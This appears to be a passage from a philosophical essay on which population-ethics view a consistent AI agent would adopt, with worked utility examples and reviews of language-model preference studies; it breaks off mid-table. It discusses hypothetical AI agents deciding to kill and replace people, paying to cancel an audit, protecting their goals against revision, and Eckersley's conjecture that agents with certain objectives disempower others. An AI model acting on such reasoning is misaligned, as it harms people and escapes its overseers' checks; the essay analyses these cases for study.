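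The standard most relevant to an AI may come from its instructions. Ngo mentions that an AI trained to be both obedient and moral might systematize these values into "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting". For an AI with this goal, a person-affecting view is an estimate of what its designers would endorse if they knew more and thought longer, and that estimate can be wrong. The AI should give up neutrality if its designers would do so after reading Francis's arguments. Otherwise, moving to the total view would be a mistake.

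An AI instructed to find out what its designers would endorse can change its view of Alice completely without changing its goal. It would protect that instruction, as Omohundro predicts, and revise all the views that depend on it as it learned more. Inconsistency in its views would matter mainly as a sign that it had misunderstood its designers, unless their considered views were also inconsistent.

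### If population ethics has no single answer

Lukas Gloor, who suggested a way out of Shah's money pump, denies that there is one correct view for an agent to find. In *Population ethics without axiology*, Gloor argues that ethics is about the interests and goals of particular beings, and that nothing is valuable independently of them. This gives fairly clear guidance when we know who will exist. But when we are deciding whom to create, it isn't settled how many interests there will be or what they will be, and we have to choose whose perspective to take.

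Gloor separates a minimal morality, summed up as "don't be a jerk", from the ambition to do the most altruistic thing possible. Minimal morality applies to everyone, while the ambition can take several forms. One person might concentrate on helping people who exist or are sure to exist. Another might also consider the interests of possible people who would be glad to have a happy life, and arrive at something like the total view. A third might give priority to possible people who wouldn't mind never existing but would mind having a bad life, and arrive at a view that opposes most procreation. Gloor considers all three defensible.

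Possible people still have some protection under each of these views. Gloor imagines a court where they could complain about their creators if someone created them to be miserable, or gave them mediocre circumstances when much better ones were easily available. Alice couldn't complain about World 1, although she could *appeal* to a creator who already wanted to benefit possible people.

This makes the inconsistencies matter less. Being equally neutral about creating a very happy Alice and a slightly happy one seems absurd if the aim is to do what is best for her. But minimal morality doesn't have that aim, so Gloor thinks it can acceptably violate transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A person-affecting altruist has likewise chosen to focus on other people, and doesn't need a complete theory of what would be best for Alice.

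The defence works better for a person than for a machine that has to act on its view at scale. Gloor admits that the reach of minimal morality is vague and that the non-identity problem remains unsolved. A parent can tolerate that vagueness, but a system that creates millions of minds has to decide how far minimal morality reaches, and if it decides inconsistently, it can still waste resources by its own standards. Gloor's view explains why neutrality needn't be a moral error, but it doesn't stop the money pump.

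Gloor holds that altruists with different ambitions should all respect minimal morality towards existing people, so a total utilitarian may not turn a flourishing population into a larger and less happy one unless enough of its members agree. But defensible views can recommend very different things about settling a distant galaxy with new people. An AI trying to work out what its designers would endorse could find that several of them had reflected carefully, made no mistakes, and still disagreed about the galaxy. Better reasoning wouldn't tell it which of them to follow, so it would have to ask them how they wanted to settle the disagreement.

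## Whether consistency alone selects the total view

An agent that revises its judgments about Alice to make them consistent has many views to choose from. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't restrict what the agent values, so it could satisfy them by caring only about how many cars are red.

### One choice and six answers

Suppose that ten people exist and nobody else has ever lived. An AI can leave them alone, and each will have a lifetime welfare of 50. Or it can kill them now, which limits them to 20 each, and create twenty new people who will have 40 each. Here are five kinds of utility function it might have, where w_i is the lifetime welfare of person i:

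- Total view: Σ w_i, summed over everyone who ever lives.
- Critical-level view: Σ (w_i − c), summed over everyone, where c is the critical level (the neutral level in Broome's formula).
- Average view: Σ w_i divided by the number of people who ever live.
- Fixed-list view: Σ w_i, summed over the ten existing people only.
- Tenfold discount: Σ w_i for the ten, plus one tenth of Σ w_i for everyone else.

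| Utility function | Leave the ten alone | Kill and replace them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | Replace |
| Critical level of 10 | 400 | 700 | Replace |
| Critical level of 35 | 150 | −50 | Keep |
| Average | 50 | 33.3 | Keep |
| Fixed list | 500 | 200 | Keep |
| Tenfold discount | 500 | 280 | Keep |

On a critical-level view with critical level c, the two options are worth 500 − 10c and 1,000 − 30c, so the AI replaces the ten whenever c is below 25. An AI that discounts newcomers replaces the ten whenever it gives newcomers a weight above 0.375.

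The discount in the table is constant, unlike the one that Shah's trader exploited. Shah's agent gave Alice's happiness full weight once she was going to exist, but a tenth of that weight when her existence was again in question. An agent that always uses a weight of one tenth pays up to 2 units to move from World 1 to World 2 and up to 6 more to move to World 3, and demands at least 8 to return to World 1, so the trader gains nothing.

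Except for the fixed list, all of these functions rank World 3 above World 2, so they can't be neutral about creating Alice at both welfare levels. For example, with a critical level of 35, creating her at 80 adds 45 and creating her at 20 subtracts 15.

The functions also treat killing as bad only because it shortens good lives. An AI could just as consistently add up everyone's welfare and then subtract 60 for each person it kills. Replacing the ten would then be worth 1,000 − 600, or 400, and the AI would leave them alone.

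### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows the choice. It applies when the same people exist whatever happens. Suppose that each person maximizes expected utility, and so does the AI that chooses on their behalf. Suppose also that whenever one gamble is at least as good as another for every person, the AI ranks it at least as high overall. Then the AI must value outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

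The AI's value for a gamble can depend only on each person's expected utility. If someone tosses a coin to decide between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two gambles, and the AI's value for the coin toss is the average of its values for the two gambles. The AI's value must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, possibly plus a constant, because no other formula always preserves averages in this way.

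*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves the weights open. The theorem's utilities also need not be amounts of welfare, and Cibinel explains that it becomes an argument for utilitarianism only when we equate the two. Suppose people are cautious and regard a welfare of 25 for certain as exactly as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Their utility could then be the square root of their welfare, which gives both options an expected utility of 5. If we add up these utilities, giving 25 each to two people (5 + 5) is as good as giving 100 to one and nothing to the other (10 + 0), although the second option contains twice as much welfare.

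Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle whether to create Alice, because it assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) extend the approach to populations that vary in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. Their central condition is, roughly, that one option is better than another if it gives people who are certain to exist better prospects and leaves everyone else unaffected. The condition doesn't compare existing with never existing, because the people whose prospects improve exist either way.

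One of their examples shows how this rules out the average view. Ann exists only if a fair coin lands heads, and her welfare is then 1. Bob exists either way. One policy gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the other gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is better for Bob, who has the same chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets 9 instead of 7, and it makes no difference to Ann. But average welfare is 1 on heads and 7 on tails under the first policy, and 5 on heads and 1 on tails under the second. The average view therefore ranks the first policy higher, with an expected average of 4 rather than 3.

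The average view also violates separability across people, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect. Parfit objected that research into the welfare of ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that, as the number of unaffected people grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is those people's average welfare. In the replacement case, this doesn't take many people. If the AI learns that seventeen people with a welfare of 10 each lived and died long ago, the average is about 24.8 if it leaves the ten alone and 24.9 if it replaces them, so learning about the seventeen would lead an AI with the average view to kill the ten and replace them.

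Gustafsson and colleagues also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, and that any two outcomes are comparable when no risk is involved. Together with a few technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the value of an outcome is

Σ [φ(w_i) − φ(c)], summed over everyone who exists,

where φ is some continuous, increasing function and c is the critical level. If φ is just welfare itself, this is the critical-level view in the table. If φ flattens out at higher levels, benefits to worse-off people count for more.

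The theorem assumes that it doesn't matter who has the welfare, which excludes the fixed list and the tenfold discount. Without that assumption, Gustafsson and colleagues derive a sum in which different people can count differently. Without completeness, the critical level can become a set of levels, as *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) shows for one framework that allows gaps. Even with every assumption in place, the critical level c could be 0, 10 or 35. Gustafsson and colleagues call the whole family of views "total" for simplicity, but an agent following some of these views would kill the ten, and an agent following others wouldn't.

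### What each complete ranking gives up

An agent might hope to choose among these functions by rejecting any with terrible implications. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that this would leave it with nothing. In the summary given by *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions:

- The Repugnant Conclusion: enough lives barely worth living can be better than any given population of very happy people.
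- The Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add a few people with terrible lives than many people with good ones.
- The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: a population can be better than an equally large one in which everyone is equally happy, although it contains less welfare and distributes it less equally.
- Anti-Dominance: a population can be better than an equally large one although everyone in it is less happy than their counterpart in the other.
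- Anti-Addition: it can be bad to add a group of people but better to add a larger and worse-off group.
- Extreme Priority: no number of excellent new lives can make up for moving one person from a life barely worth living to one slightly below that.

The total view can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion even with small numbers. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) gives an example in which a population of 101 people at welfare level 1 is better than a population of ten people at level 10.

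The average view implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding a hundred people at 1 to Sakamoto's ten lowers the average from 10 to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. Critical-level views imply it too. If the critical level is 35, adding a hundred people at 34 lowers the sum by 100, while adding one person in misery at −60 lowers it by only 95. Greaves describes a dilemma for these views. If the critical level is low, a huge population just above it is better than any population of wonderful lives, which is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising the level makes that result easier to accept, but it also means that adding better and better lives counts as bad.

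A fixed list leads to Anti-Dominance because it ranks ten listed people at welfare 10 above ten strangers at welfare 100. The tenfold discount also leads to Anti-Dominance if the listed people are at 11, since each stranger's 100 then counts as only 10.

Another theorem of Arrhenius's strengthens the Mere Addition Paradox. This version uses four populations, and the same 990 additional people exist in the last three:

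| Population | The original ten | The 990 others |
|---|---|---|
| G | 100 | do not exist |
| H | 101 | 1 |
| J | 2 | 2 |
| K | 3 | 3 |

H seems no worse than G, because the original ten are better off and the others have lives worth living. J seems at least as good as H if enough badly-off people gain from the equal distribution, and we can suppose 990 is enough. K is better than J, since everybody has more. By transitivity, K is better than G. But most people believe that some population of wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, and G could be such a population.

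The total view requires giving up this last belief. So does the tenfold discount, though it takes about ten times as many extra people to reach the same result. H is worse than G under both the average view and a critical level of 35. If only a fixed list of the original ten people counts, nothing that happens to the others can make up for the ten falling from 101 to 2.

Greaves notes that every known impossibility theorem in this field relies on rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so anyone who accepts that conclusion avoids them all. The total view satisfies all their other conditions. Some philosophers add that the conclusion seems repugnant only because our intuitions are biased. This is a strong case for the total view for an agent that finds the Repugnant Conclusion tolerable and the alternatives intolerable. But the theorems don't establish which conclusions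 are tolerable, and an agent that would rather accept Anti-Dominance can keep its list of conditions.

Philosophers also dispute whether every condition in these theorems is as compelling as it looks. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, challenges a condition sometimes presented as egalitarian. Sakamoto constructs a complete ranking that avoids both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions and still satisfies several standard axioms, including equal treatment of persons. The ranking adds a function of total welfare that has an upper limit to roughly the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

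Suppose the first term starts at 0 and can't exceed 100. Ten people at 1,000 are then worth more than 1,000. Adding one person whose life is exactly neutral reduces the second term to 0, so the outcome is worth less than 100. Under Sakamoto's ranking, it would therefore be better for all ten to fall to 100 than for that one person to exist. The ranking avoids two famous conclusions, but few people would want an AI to follow it.

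### Leaving the AI uncertain

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied these theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He thought it irresponsible to build any one conclusion into a system that makes important decisions about human lives, given how much people disagree about which conclusion to accept. He argued that such a system should either leave some outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to different rankings, rather than have a complete ranking.

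Learning values from people wouldn't avoid the problem, because human supervisors comparing pairs of outcomes can give answers that form the same circles. Eckersley also mentions a worry that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers its goals from human behaviour, may already favour person-affecting views because it pools the preferences of people who exist.

The first of Eckersley's two results about how much uncertainty an AI needs is that leaving a single comparison unranked is never enough. Suppose an AI accepts that H is at least as good as G, J is at least as good as H, and K is better than J, and tries to leave only G and K unranked. Transitivity makes K better than G, so the AI has ranked that pair too. At least two of the comparisons in the circle must therefore be uncertain. An agent with a range of neutral levels from 0 to 100 meets this requirement because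 it can't rank G against either H or K.

The second result is that if *n* conditions form a circle, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. Any transitive ranking violates at least one of the conditions, so the probabilities that the correct ranking violates each one must add up to at least 1. For the four conditions above, the AI must give at least one of them at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

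These results only set a minimum. An AI could satisfy both and still be almost certain of the total view, provided it was equally certain that the Repugnant Conclusion was acceptable. Leaving outcomes unranked can also avoid a contradiction without satisfying the condition that caused it. For example, if the condition requires G to be at least as good as K, an AI that can't rank them doesn't meet it. Sakamoto proves an impossibility theorem that holds even when some outcomes are unranked, so leaving them unranked doesn't make it possible to satisfy every attractive principle.

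It is harder to decide what the AI should do when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests several responses, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and asking a human, but admits that none is ideal. If the AI can assign each option a probability of being best, it could take the most probable one when it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask a human. For example, if it required a lead of 20 points and gave 55% to keeping the ten people and 45% to replacing them, it would ask.

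Another natural rule, averaging, would undo the proposal. An AI evenly divided between the total view and the fixed list could average their utility functions. Leaving the ten alone would then be worth (500 + 500)/2, or 500, and replacing them would be worth (1,000 + 200)/2, or 600. The AI would therefore kill the ten and replace them. It would again have one complete ranking, in which newcomers count at half weight.

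Eckersley hoped that uncertainty would also make AI systems less dangerous. He conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents whose objectives are uncertain won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception seems large, because more computing power would help an AI under the total view, a critical-level view and many others. Doubt about which view is correct therefore gives the AI little reason to leave that power with humans. An AI that must ask before it acts is safer, but the asking contributes more to its safety than the uncertainty does.

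### When total welfare has no limit

The total view has trouble with consistency if there is no limit to how much welfare the future could contain. Suppose that nobody's lifetime welfare can be above 100 or below −100. Then the total on a fixed-list view with eight billion people can't exceed 800 billion, and the average on the average view can't exceed 100. But the total view has no limit unless there is also a maximum number of people. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* argues that we can't be completely certain of any particular maximum. Critical-level views and the tenfold discount have the same problem.

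The lottery St. Jules described, which has infinite expected value, is known as the St. Petersburg game. All its prizes are finite, but an agent that values it at its expected value violates continuity. Let A be the lottery, B a sure gain of 10 and C nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of winning A, even one in a trillion, has infinite expected value and so is better than B, while a zero chance of A is just C, which is worse than B.

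Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that an agent with such preferences will pay to avoid information. Their example involves lottery tickets, but it works equally well for an AI that maximizes expected total welfare:

1. The AI has a project whose result will be finite but has an infinite expected value. An audit is about to reveal the result, and the AI can pay 50 units of welfare to cancel it.
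2. After the audit, the AI will be able to exchange the project for a new one with the same odds, at a cost of 100.
3. Whatever number the audit reveals will be finite, so the AI will make the exchange. If it lets the audit go ahead, it can expect to end up with a new project and a loss of 100.
4. Before the audit, the old and new projects are equally good, so losing 50 is better than losing 100. The AI pays to cancel the audit.

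The AI could have let the audit go ahead and kept its project without giving anything up. This is the same kind of failure that advocates of the total view attribute to other views in money-pump arguments.

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* presents an even simpler contradiction, which doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive. Suppose a lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on. Then suppose we replace each prize with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. This improves every prize, since an even chance of 3 is worth 1.5 rather than 1, an even chance of 9 is worth 4.5 rather than 3, and so on. The new lottery still pays 3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on, but the half chance of 1 has become a half chance of nothing. So the new lottery is worse, even though we replaced every prize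 with something better.

Defenders of the total view can correctly reply that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to gambles with finitely many possible results, and that the total view satisfies them all in those cases. But Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the conditions, including money pumps, apply just as well to infinite cases. These cases aren't exotic, since there is no finite list of everything we might see when we look out of a window.

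Another reply is that no AI will ever face such an audit. That may be true, but an AI is also unlikely to be offered Shah's three trades. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* argues more generally that if improbable cases aren't decisive against the total view, they shouldn't be decisive against its rivals either.

An agent could instead cap its utility. If T is total welfare and is always positive, the function T/(T + 1,000) ranks risk-free outcomes exactly as the total view does but never reaches 1. However, the agent's choices would then depend on strangers again. Suppose the AI can add 1,000 units for certain or take an even chance of adding 3,000. If nobody else exists, it prefers the certain gain, which has an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.375 for the gamble. If distant people whom it can't affect already have 100,000 units between them, it prefers the gamble. A capped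 total therefore violates separability, which was one of the main reasons for adding up welfare.

Treating all infinite prospects as incomparable is also a problem, because the agent won't care about a guaranteed extra dollar. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes new axioms that allow unbounded utilities, so the question is still open. Someone could also keep the total view as an account of which outcomes are better and adopt a separate theory of how to choose under risk. This seems the best defence, but it means Harsanyi's argument can no longer support the total view, because that argument needs principles about risk. Risk also raises a problem for the idea that a gamble's value depends only on what it offers each possible person. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) proves that this idea is inconsistent with other central principles about which outcomes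 are better.

### The premises that would select it

An agent that sets infinite cases aside and accepts every assumption Gustafsson and colleagues make must still settle φ and c to reach the total view. It settles φ by deciding that equal gains in welfare are equally valuable, regardless of who receives them or how well off that person already is.

Two further premises fix the critical level c at zero, which commits the agent to the total view. The first is that adding a person whose life is worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes the world worse. This rules out levels above zero, since a new life with welfare between zero and c would lower the sum. The second is that adding a person whose life is not worth living never makes the world better, which rules out levels below zero.

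Most people with person-affecting views already accept both premises about new lives. If they also accepted the other assumptions, they would have to conclude that creating Alice at any level above zero improves the world, and give up neutrality. So they need to reject an assumption about how an agent compares populations. With a fixed list, it matters who has the welfare. On a view with gaps, some outcomes can't be compared, and under harm minimisation, the ranking can change with the options.

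An expected-utility maximizer has to rank every pair of outcomes, so its ranking can't have gaps, and it can follow a menu-dependent rule only if it counts the available options as part of the outcome. But expected-utility theory doesn't require it to be impartial. Francis's proof of Anonymity gives an agent a reason to be impartial between possible people only if the agent already thinks it better to create a happier person than a different, less happy one. An agent with a fixed list of the ten people doesn't think so, and would leave them alive.

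## What tests of language models show

Expected-utility theory permits both a fixed list and the total view, so we can't use it to predict which one a real AI would adopt, but experiments might help. Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about its preferences, check whether the answers are consistent, and compare small models with large ones or quick answers with considered ones. If models became more impersonal as they became more consistent, that would be some evidence that consistency favours the total view. The evidence on consistency is mixed, and nobody appears to have published a test of how models judge the creation of new people.

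### Cycles in large and small models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to state a preference by answering only "A" or "B", and it saw the options in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

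P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, it should choose x about 84% of the time.

The utility function fitted larger models' preferences better. The chance that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to the average value of their possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This fits Omohundro's prediction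 that AI systems will protect their goals, but the models were only comparing descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models resist retraining.

A low overall rate of cycles doesn't show that a model would avoid the circle about Alice, because a few such triples among 500 assorted outcomes would hardly affect that rate. Suppose a model has the ordinary judgments and picks at random between worlds it considers equal. It always chooses World 3 over World 2, but it chooses World 2 over World 1 only half the time, and World 1 over World 3 half the time, so its answers form a cycle in a quarter of trials. A model that answered all three questions at random would produce cycles just as often.

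Forced choices also can't distinguish a tie from a preferential gap, because a model with either must still pick "A" or "B". The growing decisiveness that the study treats as a sign of completeness therefore doesn't show that large models have no gaps.

### Changing the question

A reader who reran part of the study with its released code suspected that models were judging which news would be more welcome, not whom to save. The reader reworded the options to state that anyone not saved would die. GPT-4o's answers implied that one atheist's life was worth 5.9 Christian lives under the original wording and 1.4 under the new one. The ratio between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. The study's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. He added that letting the models reason first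 brought the ratios much closer to one.

A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore be more stable than the strength of its preferences. That strength matters in population ethics. In the case where an AI could kill ten people and replace them, a fourfold change in the weight it gave the newcomers could reverse its decision.

Rewording affects moral verdicts as well as exchange rates. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote everyday dilemmas while keeping the underlying conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. This could easily happen with Alice, because a story told in her voice makes it easy to forget that she might never exist.

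### Ladders of better outcomes

A utility function can fit one set of choices and still fail to predict choices among slightly different outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested for this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a "ladder" of seven rungs. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If a model has coherent values, making an outcome better should never make the model choose it less often.

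The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences never dipped. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had completed only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could tell which rungs were better, since they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time when directly comparing two rungs from the same ladder.

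OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came in three sizes, which had these scores:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability. They also note that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Another version of GLM-4.5, however, scored lower with reasoning on (70.7%) than with it off (79.5%).

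The two studies disagree less than they appear to. A sequence fails if there is a dip at any of its six steps, so if the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps went the right way. Large models' preferences seem to be orderly overall but unreliable in individual cases.

Reliability also varies by subject. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for ladders about life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learn from. If so, models are unlikely to be consistent about population ethics, because its literature contains good defences of incompatible views.

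### Two rankings in one model

Most studies treat cycles as random errors around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, the inconsistencies were too large and too regular to be explained by a single ranking with independent noise. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The pattern persisted when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options the same.

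A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's new answers better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings may not all reflect values, since it also took nearly 5 to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city has more people.

A model could produce the ordinary judgments about Alice by mixing two rankings, neither of which is neutral about her existence. Suppose half of its answers follow the total view and the other half follow a ranking with World 1 first, then World 3, then World 2. Over many trials, the model will choose World 1 half the time against either of the others, and it will always choose World 3 over World 2. Asking all three questions in one conversation might reveal the mixture, if the model keeps to one ranking throughout.

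### Extra options and inconsistent prices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the independence of irrelevant alternatives directly. They asked 12 models to choose between two investments, A and B, with different returns and risks, then added a third that was worse than both on each count. The third option shouldn't affect the odds of choosing A over B. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the index for each comparison is

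2 / (1 + e^|D|),

which is 1 when the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as they move further apart.

Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A single comparison would score 0.122 if adding the third option changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold. Transitivity scores were much higher, between 0.857 and 1. The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first.

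These scores do not support menu-dependent moral views. Under harm minimisation, adding World 3 matters because Alice could then have had 80. Adding a bad investment that nobody should choose provides no such reason. Buchanan and Foster found that the models with the lowest scores also tended to favour an option because of its position in the list. The extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred A to B, and would change its choice only when the two were close.

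In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used prices as another check of consistency. They described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the answers follow a single utility function, that change should equal the difference between what the person would pay for each offer, after allowing for the listed prices.

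Depending on the model, between 41.7% and 87.5% of comparisons between the two methods showed a statistically clear mismatch, and in 2.1% to 12.5% the methods favoured opposite offers. Even the best-fitting utility function was off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results don't directly show that their own values are inconsistent.

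The same check would detect the contradiction about Alice. An agent with the ordinary judgments would assign a value of zero to a move from World 1 to either of the other worlds, but would give up to 60 units of existing people's welfare to move from World 2 to World 3.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A model's answers about its preferences may reveal little about what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the work won a competition, and they varied whether the model ranked that outcome high or low.

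Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt simply told them to try hard. When the prompt promised a harmful outcome, their work won 40.5% of comparisons against work from prompts that promised nothing.

This is good evidence that not every fitted utility is a goal the model pursues. But preferences could still affect what a model does when it has to choose the outcome itself. An AI deciding which digital minds to run faces a choice much like those in the original questions, whereas a model writing an essay has to connect a distant reward to the quality of its prose.

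### Reasoning, groups and utilitarian answers

Reasoning seems to move models towards expected-utility theory. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the theory's axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often. These models also tended to maximize expected gains without being told what to aim for. One of them, Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Prompting it to simulate fear could stop it from gambling almost entirely.

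The total view also specifies what to maximize, and the closest evidence on that part of the view comes from trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a person in front of the trolley. Utilitarians generally accept both sacrifices, while many other people accept only the first.

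Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave decisively more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3, using four versions of each prompt. GPT-4o said yes only 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?", mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer, but 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. All four models said yes at least 94% of the time to the question about permissibility and to a version that described the case in full. The apparent effect of reasoning in the standard case was therefore mainly due to the wording of the prompt.

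Part of the footbridge result held up. With the full description, o3-mini endorsed pushing 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the two models without reasoning never did. But when the prompt asked whether pushing was permissible, o3's rate fell to 9% and that of GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first, rose to 92%. GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to an identical prompt about the standard case also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days.

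Discussion among models has a more regular effect. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate harmful acts that would benefit more people. Each model rated the acts alone, and then copies of it discussed the same dilemmas in pairs or threes. When the dilemma involved directly harming someone, discussion multiplied the odds of a more approving rating by about 1.8. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences. The models seemed to shift because they paid less attention to moral rules or became more impartial, and some became more willing to benefit strangers over people close to them.

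### Why trolley cases don't test views about new people

Everyone in a trolley problem already exists, so the same six people count under presentism, necessitarianism, harm minimisation, a view that counts only a fixed list of everyone alive, and the total view. If only welfare matters, saving the five is better under all of these views, so a model that pushes the person off the footbridge every time could hold any of them. Always refusing to push is compatible with the view that happy new lives make the world better, if the model also holds that killing is wrong.

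Psychologists distinguish two parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to harm some people to help others (instrumental harm) and equal concern for everyone. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measures both, and most of the 15 models it covers strongly endorse equal concern and strongly reject instrumental harm. This combination matches neither the human sample nor any standard moral theory. Judged by trolley problems alone, these models would look opposed to utilitarianism, although they accept its equal concern for everyone.

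Equal concern for everyone doesn't settle the question about Alice either, because it leaves open who "everyone" includes. Someone can care equally about all eight billion people alive and still not care whether any more people ever exist. So when discussion makes a model more impartial between friends and strangers, it may not move the model any closer to the total view.

Raisonne's informal post *Do LLMs prefer negative utilitarianism?* reports that frontier models almost always choose preventing a unit of suffering over creating a unit of happiness, even when the amounts, probabilities and populations change. The post attributes this to cautious habits learned in safety training. The preference resembles the Asymmetry, but the happiness could go to an existing person or a new one, and the total view and person-affecting views disagree only about happiness for the new one.

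### Putting Alice's case to a model

*population ethics is a big deal which is why i made this*, a quiz written for people, could serve as a template for testing language models. Readers accept or reject principles such as the transitivity of "better than", and the quiz then identifies contradictions in their answers and the unwelcome conclusions they have accepted. One reader finished with no contradictions and three unwelcome conclusions.

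For a model, a researcher could present Alice's worlds in pairs and then all together, and let it answer that two worlds are equally good or can't be ranked. A further pair would compare World 3 with a version of World 1 in which one existing person gains a single unit of welfare. The answers would separate the main views:

| View | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | All three | 3 or improved 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
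| Total view | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
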